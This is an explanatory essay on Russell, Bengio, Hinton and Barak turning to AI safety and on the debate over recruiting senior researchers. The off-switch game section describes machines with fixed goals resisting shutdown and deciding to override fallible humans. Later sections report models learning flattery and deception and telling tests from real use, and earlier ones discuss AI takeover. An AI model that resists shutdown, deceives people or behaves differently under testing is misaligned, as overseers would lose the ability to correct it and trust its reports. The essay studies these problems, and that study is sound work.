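# Senior Machine Learning Academics Who Turned to AI Safety, and What Their Cases Say About Recruiting Others

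## The four researchers and the dispute over recruiting people like them

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. A large part of it is alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The field is small, and the people who fund and staff it disagree about where its next researchers should come from. Some want to recruit senior researchers, meaning people already established in another field, such as machine learning or mathematics. Others would rather train newcomers, mostly through fellowships, which last several months and teach people, usually early in their careers, to do safety work.

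Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Boaz Barak, the obvious cases to argue from, were all established researchers before they took up the risks of advanced AI. They then did quite different things, which limits what anyone can conclude from them as a group.

### The four moves

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook. In August 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley with $5,555,550 over five years from the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder (CHAI, 2016). He had already been pressing for safety research for some years. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quotes him as saying that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on large-scale risks from technology, had funded some of his earlier work.

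Bengio began his research career in 1986. By his own account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), his focus was purely scientific for most of that career. He received a Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, alongside Hinton for advances in deep learning, according to his website. At a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, he said he would "reorient" his research, according to Snyder's *Yoshua Bengio to focus on safe applications for AI* (2023).

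Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, had worked on AI for more than three decades and had helped popularise backpropagation, a widely used method of training neural networks. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) covered his departure from Google, which became public on 1 May 2023, when he was 75. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

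Barak came from a more distant field. He is a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard who worked on cryptography and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers. *Curriculum Vitae* (Barak, 2025) lists his post at OpenAI, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), as starting in January 2024. The post appears under "extended visits" because he kept his Harvard chair. He works on alignment and safety at OpenAI, according to his short biography. His CV also lists a talk at an OpenAI alignment workshop in February 2023 and a joint government grant that year for theoretical work on the safety of generative AI, so his interest also came before the job. According to his homepage, he planned to work part time at both Harvard and OpenAI from autumn 2025.

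### What "turning to safety" can mean

A turn to safety is a lasting change in what a researcher works on or speaks about, so signing a statement isn't enough. The definition still covers activities with little in common.

Hinton gave up a research job to speak publicly, and people listened because of his reputation. Someone can do this well without a talent for safety research.

Bengio changed his research, although his first public description of the change was loose. He told the Toronto audience that he would work on applications that were "not dangerous or very safe", in areas like health care or the environment. That could include building an AI system for drug discovery, which may well be harmless but is not safety research. His later description is firmer. In *Introducing LawZero*, he presents his safety organisation as the result of a scientific direction he took up in 2023.

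Russell built an institution, which takes skills a brilliant researcher may lack, such as raising money and attracting collaborators. At the launch, he said he hoped to find PhD students and postdocs and to start training the researchers who would carry the work forward. A funder who backed this senior researcher was therefore also paying to train junior ones.

Barak took a safety post at a company. Such posts require a job offer and come with the employer's restrictions. When Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, took a year to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, he told his blog's readers that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that they shouldn't expect proprietary information from him.

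Much of the dispute over recruiting is only about research. If famous scientists turned out to be poor alignment researchers, that would be a strong reason not to hire them for that work, but it would have almost no bearing on whether Hinton was right to leave Google.

### Paying for the best

*Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) makes the boldest case for recruiting established people. It proposes paying people such as Terence Tao, one of the world's foremost mathematicians, about $5 million to work on alignment for a year. Colbourn posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

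Invitations would go to winners of the top prizes, or to anyone a panel of leading alignment researchers would want on their "dream team". Invitees would first attend a two-week retreat, with a week of assigned reading, then a week of seminars and dinners with people from the field. Those who engaged seriously could then take a longer sabbatical, with pay that did not depend on results and no requirement to publish.

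Colbourn wants to recruit at the very top mainly because other programmes already look for promising students. He also thinks that, because alignment has no settled methods yet, a newcomer of great ability might need only a week with the core readings and could benefit from a fresh perspective. And he thinks alignment suits a lone genius better than climate change does. A new energy source still needs a worldwide roll-out, whereas an alignment solution might only need acceptance from a small group and use in a single system, the first one powerful enough to matter. The proposal relies heavily on this last claim, which depends on alignment having a proof-like solution at all.

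Colbourn acknowledges that prize winners tend to be older and may adapt less easily to new ways of thinking, but he thinks their deep technical knowledge could make up for this. He also suggests approaching their graduate students. He thinks it would be silly to supervise prize winners like junior researchers and would instead offer them a sounding board. He worries more that some recruits would drift into capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more able rather than safer) or produce clever but irrelevant papers that everyone felt obliged to take seriously.

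Colbourn's precedents are mixed. Huawei hired four winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, but by his own account all of them kept working close to their earlier research. The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies did get mathematicians to change subject. Aaronson is the closest match, but his case slightly weakens the argument for the $5 million figure. He seems to have switched because blog commenters asked him point-blank what it would take and Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, followed with a serious offer. He had also known about alignment for years. If he is typical, the field should ask more people before it offers more money.

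No organisation took up the plan. Colbourn wrote in March 2023 that he had made many private inquiries without success, and in a later comment that people at the main funders knew of the idea but none was keen enough to try even the retreat. By then, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he thought it was too late for such a fellowship to be the best option, and his first priority was a global moratorium on developing human-level AI. Nobody tried the plan, so the funders' refusal isn't evidence that it would have failed. One commenter on the proposal suspected that money was the wrong way to recruit people. The commenter saw AI safety as more of a Bay Area scene than a research community and thought many capable scientists would not fit in socially, so the first step should be to make the field blander and more professional.

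Another plan from the same movement puts recruiting many researchers ahead of recruiting eminent ones. The plan is to persuade capabilities researchers to switch to safety through one-to-one conversations, learn from experience which arguments work, and raise the prestige of safety until capabilities work is seen like a job at an oil company, well paid but not much admired. Each researcher who switched would add one person to safety and remove one from capabilities.

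Critics doubted that recruiting a capabilities researcher helps much in both ways claimed, by adding to safety and by slowing capabilities. Suppose progress in a field grows with the logarithm of effort, so that each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. With *S* people in safety and *C* in capabilities, moving one person across adds roughly 1/*S* to safety and takes roughly 1/*C* from capabilities. If *C* is a hundred times *S*, the slowdown is a hundredth the size of the gain. Nearly all the benefit then comes from having one more safety researcher, and a good student would do as well. Supporters answered that fewer than a thousand people drive general capabilities, which would make *C* small and the slowdown large enough to matter. Both sides were guessing at the numbers. The critics also pointed out that several prominent AI researchers had already spent dozens of hours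 on the arguments about risk without being convinced.

Eminent researchers might also be valuable because they bring others with them. When Bengio began publishing on AI risk in 2023, a LessWrong commenter on his essay about rogue AIs hoped that he and Hinton would push some of the top researchers in their networks into safety, or at least make the subject more respectable among them. This benefit wouldn't depend on either man solving a technical problem.

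### Expecting little from them

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades when he published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster. In points 38 to 40, he explains why recruiting talent is unlikely to help.

In point 38, Yudkowsky argues that most people in the field choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, and that the field could not recognise real progress if it occurred. He therefore thinks a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. In point 39, he says he saw the difficulties without anyone pointing them out, and he finds it hard to hope for real alignment work from "somebody who previously sat around waiting" for a persuasive argument. A researcher who changed course only after seeing ChatGPT does not meet this standard. Yudkowsky admits that he does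 not know how to train others to see the difficulties unprompted.

In point 40, Yudkowsky directly answers schemes like Colbourn's: "You cannot just pay $5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses". He argues that such people earned their reputations in fields where it is soon clear which results are good, and that they may do less well without that feedback. They also chose fields in which their talent would be easy to see, which may not be the fields that most needed it. He thinks they probably don't know where the real difficulties lie and could not tell good alignment work from bad. The funders couldn't either unless he evaluated everything for them, and he says he lacks the stamina for that.

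He concedes that people with real high-powered talent, "especially if they're still in their 20s", who are interested and have done the reading, are more likely to make a core contribution than someone picked at random. He would also have more hope, though not significant hope, if funders separated a credible promise of big money after the fact to anyone who produces good work from advance payments to people who might produce it later. In point 43, he imagines a surviving world where half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. He evidently thinks such people are useful if they start early enough.

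Colbourn quotes point 40 at length and grants that it may be true. He replies that the question deserves an experiment by now, and he offered to put a significant fraction of his own net worth into one. Others rejected the premise about feedback. They said the most famous mathematicians became famous by opening up new areas of thought, which is about as far from a tight feedback loop as research gets. They also asked who was qualified to turn Tao down, given that nobody has ever aligned a general AI. A sceptic answered that English professors can judge whether Tao writes well, even though he far outclasses them at mathematics.

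The problem of judging work is the strongest part of Yudkowsky's case, but if nobody can recognise progress in alignment, fellowships can't select or grade their twenty-five-year-olds either. The only objections specific to senior people are that their fame is evidence of skill at a different kind of problem, and that they needed persuading.

### Training newcomers

People who favour newcomers often add that people past a certain age are much less likely to change their beliefs, and that a mathematician who has spent a whole career on pure mathematics may no longer be able to redirect that talent. This is false as an absolute rule, since Hinton was 75 when he left Google and Bengio was more than 35 years into his career. It could easily be true on average, but its proponents offered no data.

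Several figures support the case for fellowships. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what the field has published about its own hiring, Zurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026 alone, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. Young people are also cheap to reach. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, had only three employees until spring 2026.

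The 80% figure needs some care because it comes from MATS itself. Zurek doubts that fellowships in general do much better and sees reasons they might do worse. More importantly, anyone who applies to a programme with those odds is probably already set on the field. A retention rate doesn't measure a fellowship's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what its alumni did and what they would have done without it, though MATS did report a significant counterfactual effect in 2024. Advocates of senior recruitment have no comparable figure.

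The newcomer strategy runs into a problem when graduates look for jobs. According to Zurek, John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and found that experienced researchers are so scarce that organisations only want juniors who can already work without much supervision. Recent progress in AI is shifting demand further towards senior people. Research managers are especially hard to find, although a good one need not be a great researcher. Zurek concludes that new training programmes would still be worthwhile if they targeted more senior people or the remaining gaps in hiring.

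*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) estimates that between 1,100 and a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI. By that estimate, one year's fellows are about as numerous as the people already in the field, most of whom are not free to mentor. The estimate is uncertain, and Zurek, who had been around AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on material from MATS, knew of no high-quality estimate later than 2023. But the shortage of supervisors would disappear only if the figures were wrong by a large factor.

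This strengthens the case for recruiting senior people, though not quite Colbourn's version of it. A fellow needs a supervisor who knows how research goes wrong and has time to meet every week. Tao would not fill that role on a private sabbatical. A professor who runs a centre, as Russell does, or who teaches a university course on AI safety, as Barak did at Harvard in autumn 2025, comes much closer to filling it.

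Fellowships are also a poor fit for established people. *A proposed strategy* points out that someone with a career can't reasonably quit, take a large pay cut and join a three-month programme with no job promised at the end. It proposes headhunting people by track record instead. The model is Praxis, an event whose organisers picked champion debaters from competition results, invited them directly, gave them some reading and two days of talks, and then helped the interested ones with applications. The essay raises the possibility of doing the same for mathematicians and physicists. However, it doesn't report how many debaters changed careers, and it is mainly about communications, operations and management, where previous experience carries over more clearly than in alignment research. One commenter doubted that all the friction should be removed, since friction filters for commitment.

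### Where the views part

The competing plans differ on two factual questions: what would persuade senior researchers to move into AI safety, and what they would then produce. Colbourn's plan relies on money, prestige and a direct request, while those who favour recruiting newcomers expect most established researchers to stay where they are. Yudkowsky predicts that those who do move will produce little of value in alignment research, but a supervisor, a centre or a credible public warning would also be a useful result of recruiting them.

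The last disagreement is over how typical the known cases are. Conn reported that when the Open Philanthropy Project funded CHAI in 2016, it said Russell seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. That was a good reason to back Russell, but it also means that the funder, which had been looking, had found no one else as senior who was as focused on those risks.

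## What changed their minds

There are three possible explanations for why these four turned to AI safety: arguments about risk, evidence of what AI could do, and personal contact or a job offer. Each fits at least one of them. But evidence mattered more than advocates of persuasion would like, and recruiters can't control when it arrives.

### Arguments

Russell is the best example of someone persuaded by argument alone, since he took up the subject years before anyone had built a capable language model. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he traces his concern to a David Lodge novel about academics, which made him think of a question for the leading figures in AI: "What if you succeed?" The field had always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI, but hardly anyone in it had considered what would happen next. A few years later, he and Peter Norvig began their textbook. They called the final section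 of the first edition (1995) "What If We Do Succeed?" and described possible good and bad outcomes there without reaching a firm conclusion.

It took Russell much longer to make this a cause. In 2013 he put nearly the same question to a panel at a major AI conference. *The Future of AI*, his slides for that panel, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. It also gives reasons to expect success: progress was accelerating, companies and militaries were racing, and the field might soon have a roadmap. He could not have made all of these observations about the state of AI back in 1995.

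By early 2014 Stuart Russell sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He seems to have been worried about AI before he had much idea what to do about it. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty* reports that one of his main ideas came to him on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014, while he was listening to a choral piece on his way to a rehearsal. It struck him that designers should build AI to support moments like that one.

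Wolchover interviewed him the following year for *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), and his answers included both argument and evidence. He found the argument about value alignment most convincing: if people build a system that is extremely good at optimising some goal, and the goal is slightly wrong, they get the wrong thing in enormous quantities. His example of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He also described a program that had learned to play video games. Its designers had told it to raise the score but had told it nothing about aliens, bullets, left or right. He said, "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed."

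So even Russell didn't turn to AI safety on argument alone. He had the question by 1995 but waited about 18 years to press it, by which time he thought progress was speeding up. Still, he needed much less evidence than the others. He also comes closest to Yudkowsky's standard of seeing the problem unprompted, which makes him a poor model for a campaign of persuasion.

### Evidence of what AI could do

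Reading a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019 changed very little for Bengio. In his August 2023 essay, he recalls understanding the danger of misalignment intellectually, without taking in what it meant for his own career. He still believed that AI research was good for the world on balance. He wanted some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but thought existential risk would matter only in the distant future.

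He had heard of the idea before he read the book. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, a podcast interview from late 2023, he says he came across it about a decade earlier. He supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was already very concerned about it, but he didn't pay much attention.

His reasons for carrying on were common in the field. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his lab worked so poorly that he found it hard to feel threatened. He expected society to gain large benefits long before any danger arrived. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from current systems, so he didn't see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for it yet. Most of these reasons depend on human-level AI being far off, and they are much weaker if it is close and resembles what labs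 already build.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than dismissive. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which he calls system 2 abilities. He had spent years trying to add these abilities to neural networks and had written papers about the ingredients he thought were missing. OpenAI now seemed to have made progress with the same basic design, using more computing power and more or better data.

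His own research also gave him reason to revise his estimate. For over two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that he thought might close the remaining gap. Based on all the evidence he had, he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. A colleague who had only seen the chatbots would have lacked some of this evidence.

Safety became his main concern only then. He worried that bad actors could cheaply turn a harmless-looking model to malicious use, and he signed the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. He read more widely on AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In the Obsolete interview he describes the logic as "one plus one equals two". Russell had shown him that the problem was hard, and now he thought there might be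 only a few years to solve it. Just under seven months after the release of ChatGPT, he announced in Toronto that he was changing his research direction.

Hinton changed his mind at about the same time, though a theory of his own played a larger part. He said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Hamilton, 2023, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*). He had previously thought this was 30 to 50 years away or longer (Popular Science, *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*). He knew that a few people expected it sooner, but he had disagreed with them.

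Hinton credits his change of mind to an insight about how knowledge spreads. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Digital hardware can run many copies of one network with identical weights. Each copy can train on different data and calculate changes to its weights. The changes are then pooled and applied to every copy, so all the copies learn from data that only one of them processed. Brains can't do this because no two people have the same wiring, so the connection strengths in one brain would be useless in another. People have to teach each other through language instead. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports Hinton's example of explaining quantum mechanics to somebody, which Hinton called "a long, painful process".

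Bengio repeats the argument in his essay and puts the speed of human speech at 39 bits per second. Hinton thought the technology behind ChatGPT had up to a trillion connections. At 16 bits each, that is 16 trillion bits, which would take about 13,000 years to transmit at the speed of speech and under three minutes over a data-centre link running at 100 gigabits per second. This rough comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because a weight is not a fact and many weights are redundant, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

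Still, the argument can't have changed his mind by itself, because engineers had been able to copy weights throughout his career. But the models could now do far more. Hinton pointed out that the brain has around 100 trillion connections, a hundred times as many as these models, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. That inference is shaky, because the models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and could know more even with a worse algorithm. Hinton's partial answer was that a trained model also learns new things very quickly. Recent evidence seems to have shifted his view, and the digital argument then convinced him that the machines would keep pulling ahead.

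He told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving. Brown reports that he gave his age as part of the reason, so he might have retired around then anyway. His departure is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than what he did in retirement, and weaker than a similar departure by someone in mid-career, who would be giving up much more.

### Personal contact and job offers

Job offers and contact with people worried about AI risk do little to explain why Bengio, Hinton and Russell changed their minds. Bengio worked closely with a worried student for years without changing course. Hinton left a job, and Russell raised the issue publicly before he had a centre to run. Only Barak took a safety job, and his reasons are the hardest to establish.

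In November 2022, about a week before the release of ChatGPT, Barak and Edelman explained in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) why they doubted that AI would defeat humanity by out-planning it. They accepted that AI would surpass people in many technical fields over the next few decades, but thought the usual picture of humans against AI left out the tools humans would have. They expected the contest to be between AI systems with long-term goals and people using powerful AI systems with only short-term goals, such as writing a piece of software or designing a bridge. They argued that humanity would lose control only if some powerful AI had long-term goals and was far more useful in several key domains than AI without them.

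They doubted this for several reasons. The world is chaotic, so extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer, just as better models still can't forecast the weather months ahead. They cited Swedish army entrance tests on which the heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, which suggests that long-range leaders aren't selected for raw information processing. Long-range training is also hard. If each step has a 1% chance of ending in failure, a system completes 100 steps about 37% of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it hardly ever gets a reward it could learn from. They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and saw no reason why such training would reliably give those systems the goal of taking over the world.

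Safety researchers replied in detail to Barak and Edelman's essay. One reply on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, described a system that happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. The system would then have a motive to perform well on its short-term tasks, so that further training would not change the goal. Its good performance would not prove that it lacked such a goal, and most of the essay's claims would not address the problem. Barak had therefore encountered a serious version of the safety case more than a year before he joined OpenAI.

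It didn't clearly change his mind. In April 2023 he gave a three-hour lecture on AI safety at Harvard and wrote up his thoughts in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023). He listed loss of control among seven kinds of risk, but thought it misguided to treat a pre-trained language model as an individual agent. He saw it as an engine that both good and bad actors could use.

Little of what happened next is documented. Barak posted seven essays on LessWrong between November 2022 and August 2023 and then none until January 2025, a gap that covers his move to OpenAI. He had spoken at the company's alignment workshop before the move, so he already had some contact with its safety researchers. Computing resources may have mattered too. Duffy's *'Hyped Just About Right'* places his leave from Harvard among departures to industry at a time when a Harvard AI institute had ordered almost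 400 advanced chips and Meta planned to buy 350,000. Barak came closest to stating a reason two years later, when he said in Harvard Gazette's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* (2026) that he valued combining the industry and academic perspectives, particularly for teaching AI safety. This better explains why he holds two posts than why he first went to OpenAI.

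His later writing helps show whether his views changed or only his job. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) expects AI to reach human-level technical capability within two to four years, although he thinks the economic effects will take much longer. He argues that safety will not solve itself, because technology is moving faster than the institutions that must adapt. He also argues that an automated AI scientist won't solve it in time, because companies will already have deployed powerful systems widely by then. This is far more urgent than anything in the 2022 essay.

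His sixth thought, however, is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares it to North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but is now a pariah state, because what matters is relative power. He accepts that "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, but he expects many, and thinks people will be safe as long as the aligned ones dominate. He made much the same argument in 2022, when he also suggested that the field put too much weight on alignment compared with preventing and deterring attacks. But humanity's defenders in that version were people with short-term tools. They now include aligned superintelligences, so his argument requires somebody to work out how to align them.

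So Barak's timetable probably shortened and alignment became more important to him, but he remained doubtful about a single AI overpowering everyone. It isn't clear whether the new views or the new job came first. He published the shorter timetable a year after joining OpenAI, and he thanked its chief executive, Sam Altman, for comments on the draft. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak (2025) acknowledges a potential conflict of interest in teaching the subject while working for the company. The useful point for recruiters is that he took a safety post without accepting the most alarming version of the case for taking one.

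| | Earlier belief | Exposure to safety arguments | Trigger | Time from trigger to action | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Success in AI could turn out well or badly | Raised the question himself by 1995; later drew on Good and Bostrom | No single event; faster progress by 2013 | No clear start; 18 years from textbook to panel, then three to CHAI | Argument, with some evidence |
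| Bengio | Human-level AI decades to centuries away; research good on balance | A worried student from about 2013; Russell's book in 2019 | ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | Just under seven months from ChatGPT to Toronto | Evidence, on top of an argument he already knew |
| Hinton | Smarter-than-human AI 30 to 50 years away or more | Knew that a few people expected it sooner | Recent language models and his digital argument | Months at most; told Google in March 2023 | Evidence, read through his own theory |
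| Barak | AI would transform many fields over decades but not win by planning | Debated the arguments in public from 2022 | Unknown | Unknown; 14 months from essay to job | Contact or a job offer, perhaps with evidence |

### How far to trust the accounts

Much of this comes from people's own accounts, given after they changed their minds. A scientist who has publicly changed his mind has good reason to remember being persuaded by evidence, since that is what scientists are supposed to be persuaded by. None of the four credits prestige or friends who had already turned to AI safety, but people seldom notice such influences on themselves. Bengio admits that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking.

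The details also vary between accounts. In his essay, Bengio put his old estimate at decades to centuries, but he agreed when the Obsolete interviewer gave it as 20 to 100 years. He also gives Russell's book more weight in the interview, where he says it started to dawn on him that the problem was not easy. Journalists also introduce errors. Bengio wrote the essay partly to correct a BBC headline that described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone.

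Russell's panel and Barak's doubts are recorded in documents from the time, which are better evidence than memory. Hinton spoke within weeks of giving notice, and Bengio wrote within months of changing his mind. The dates and order of events are therefore fairly reliable. The causes are less certain, and the evidence for what Bengio and Hinton used to believe comes almost entirely from memory.

People who favour persuasion can still reply that Bengio was slowly persuaded by argument. Evidence can't be the whole explanation, because his colleagues saw the same chatbots and, as he says, still disagreed strongly about the risks. Perhaps he read GPT-4 as a warning because Russell had already taught him why a capable system might be dangerous. The "one plus one" remark fits this explanation well.

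The reply is plausible, but the other cases give it little support. Hinton reached a similar conclusion in the same months without crediting any book. Barak knew the arguments at least as well as Bengio did but ended up much less alarmed. Bengio also did most of his safety reading in 2023, after his timeline had changed, so without the earlier exposure he might have reached the same conclusion a few weeks later. His own research on reasoning could explain just as well why he took GPT-4 more seriously than others did.

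If early argument does prepare people, though, recruiters have been judging its effect too soon. Anyone who had checked on Bengio a year after he read *Human Compatible* would have concluded that the argument hadn't worked. It could also have prepared the prominent researchers who spent dozens of hours on the arguments without being convinced. But that becomes less likely as time passes, because a researcher who was only waiting for evidence has had plenty since GPT-4. Barak wrote in early 2026 that capabilities were still improving exponentially.

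## What each has produced since

Yudkowsky predicted that recruits like these would do little useful alignment research. Russell has the longest record for testing that prediction, with ten years of work from his own centre. Bengio has far more funding but hasn't yet demonstrated a product. Barak helps train a frontier lab's models, and Hinton hasn't tried to do safety research.

### Russell: the assistance game

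CHAI is best known for the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine starts with a range of guesses and narrows them down by watching what the person does.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used this idea to work out when a machine would let someone switch it off. A machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The machine in their model can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to allow it.

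Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs would allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to obey, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

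Now suppose the person makes the wrong call with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 - *e*) - 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 - 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 this falls to 2, the same as acting at once. If *e* is higher, the machine does better by ignoring the person.

The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. If the machine thinks the action is good with probability *p*, above one half, acting is worth 20*p* - 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* - 10*e*. Deferring is better only when *e* is below 1 - *p*, so the machine defers only to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be. If it is 99% sure, the person must be wrong less than 1% of the time. If it is certain, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge, and it expects to lose by deferring to a fallible one.

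Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which clearly shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a sufficiently capable machine might regard adults in much the same way.

The machine could also be certain and mistaken. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the machine's model of human goals removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. This is a serious objection because people want an off switch largely to guard against programmers' errors. Carey prefers systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a very unsure machine defers so readily that it isn't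 much use.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. The machine is uncertain which utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) the person has, but its design assumes that the person has one. If some human values can't be compared on a single scale, there is no correct function for it to find. This is probably tolerable in a machine that helps build a house, but it is a bigger problem in one meant to learn what humanity wants.

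For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a CHAI paper that Russell co-authored, applies them to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. The assistant's neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose what to do.

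A simulated person working alone took 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the simulated person took 158 actions and the pair completed 80%, of which the assistant built about a third. A standard reinforcement learning method contributed nothing. Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

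That is real progress, but the result is still limited to Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work and describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, as the dominant technique. A model trained with RLHF also learns goals from people, but the training doesn't encourage it to stay unsure about what the user wants, which the off-switch result depends on. So CHAI's central idea has had little direct influence on how companies train today's models.

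Some of CHAI's other work applies more directly to existing systems. Its *Progress Report* describes how its researchers beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that no human would fall for, which showed that excellent average performance can hide glaring weaknesses.

CHAI may have had more influence through its people. It announced in 2021 that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the off-switch paper, had become an assistant professor at MIT, and that Karthika Mohan was going to Oregon State University. Two others were leaving for Google Research and the self-driving car company Cruise, and a fifth was starting a master's degree. Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at CHAI, later did safety research at Google DeepMind. Adam Gleave, another CHAI doctoral student, co-founded FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. These are good outcomes, but people who get into Berkeley's doctoral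 programme tend to do well anyway, and we can't calculate a success rate from a few examples.

### Bengio: a scientific report and a machine without goals

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit in November 2023. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work, and it makes no policy recommendations. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and some 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel.

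The second edition, published in February 2026, warned that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. The field moves too quickly for a yearly report, so Bengio's team also published two short updates in late 2025. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, but it is hard to identify a law passed because of it.

Bengio's main technical project is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he blames two stages of current training for AI misbehaviour. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and absorb some of those goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for achieving things, including human approval, which a model can win by flattery or deception.

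Scientist AI is supposed to avoid both sources of goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Before training, software rewrites most text as a record of who said what. "The drug is safe" becomes "the company wrote that the drug is safe", and the system separately estimates whether the claim is true. The system can then learn that people lie and pursue power without learning to talk like them.

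Training also uses a fixed set of data. Nobody rewards the system or chooses between versions of it based on what happens after it answers, so it has no direct incentive to steer the world. It can still predict the effects of actions, including its own answers. When another AI proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and ordinary, inspectable code blocks the action if the risk is too high.

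The safety case addresses the worry that such a system could turn out dangerous anyway. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their conditions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, before training makes any of them more likely. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

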